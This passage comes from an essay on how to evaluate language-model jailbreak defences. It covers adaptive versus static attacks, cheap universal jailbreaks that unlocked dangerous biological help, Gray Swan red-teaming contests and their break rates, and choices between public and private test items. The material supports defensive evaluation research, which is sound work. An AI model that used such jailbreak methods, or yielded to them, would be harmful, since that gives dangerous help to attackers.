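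In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with near-zero reported attack success rates and found that adaptive attacks beat most of them over 90 percent of the time. They argue against testing a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, because known attacks are usually easy to block and real attackers will change their methods. In their view, tests of language-model defences are now worse in this respect than tests of image defences were a decade ago.

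Part of the disagreement is about what a test should measure. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and ask whether a defence can be broken at all. FAR.AI is more concerned with how cheaply someone can break it, because a terrorist who is refused by one model can try another. Failing a static test is strong evidence that a model is cheap to break, because if random combinations of known techniques unlock dangerous help for $58, an adaptive attacker can do at least as well.

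Passing a static test is much weaker evidence, as AutoAttack's failures showed for images. FAR.AI accepts this and calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Nasr and colleagues' argument therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

Adaptive tests are harder to use for rankings. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and mostly followed the test procedure from that defence's original paper. They warn that their results are not necessarily comparable between defences.

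Gray Swan's public contests are a compromise, since people can adapt their attacks but don't know which model they are attacking. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. The break rate ranged from 0.3 percent of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Because almost three quarters of participants never succeeded, a contest with more experts would probably produce higher rates for the same models. Scores are therefore easier to compare within one contest than across contests.

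Prize money also affects who takes part. The contest that Gray Swan relaunched in October offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A larger prize could attract better attackers, which would make the models look weaker even if they hadn't changed.

### Public or private items

Public test items let outsiders find mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues needed to read the requests in a jailbreak study to show that many supposedly harmful ones were ordinary questions. Gray Swan's items are private, so readers have to trust the company's own checks. But developers can train on public items, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Publishing a working jailbreak also helps attackers.

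Private items may not be secret from the companies being tested. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every prompt and could keep a copy unless an agreement forbids it. Anthropic also helped develop one of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmarks. FAR.AI gives developers the unredacted version of its report so they can fix the weaknesses, but a later improvement on the same attacks may only mean that the developer blocked those specific attacks.

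Some tests publish part of their items. Scale AI ranks models using public *FORTRESS* prompts and a private set, and Kelly and colleagues released about 20 percent of their questions. Readers can inspect the public part, and evaluators can compare scores on the two parts. A model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them.

This check isn't very sensitive on Humanity's First Exam, which has about 109 public questions and 435 private ones. If a model is right 97 percent of the time, its public and private scores would have to differ by about 3.6 points to stand out from chance. But memorizing every public question would raise its public score by only three points, from 97 to 100. The strict score leaves more room for a difference, but it has fewer independent results because it combines the questions into families.

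For jailbreak tests, the best arrangement is probably to publish the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and an outline of the harmful requests, while keeping the working attacks private. Independent researchers with access to the attacks could check a sample. FAR.AI comes fairly close to this, because it publishes its method and error rates and offers the unredacted report to governments, safety institutes and established researchers.

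### Keeping a test comparable while renewing it

Language model tests need updating sooner than sets of test photographs do, because developers patch known attacks and models improve quickly. But each change makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week contest to collect new questions for Google's exam, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong. Adding these tasks to the exam could lower scores even if the models stay the same.

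As with the successors to ImageNet-C, evaluators can separate the two effects by running the same models on both tests. FAR.AI tried the same expert attacks on two versions of Grok. Ten were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Because both versions faced the same attacks, the difference can't come from a change in the test.

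This kind of overlap is possible only while the old model is available. Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run new attacks on it, and its published scores apply only to the old test. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone who keeps a copy can test it again years later. Including a few of them in every version of a test would give evaluators a permanent reference point, if they also kept the software and settings the same.
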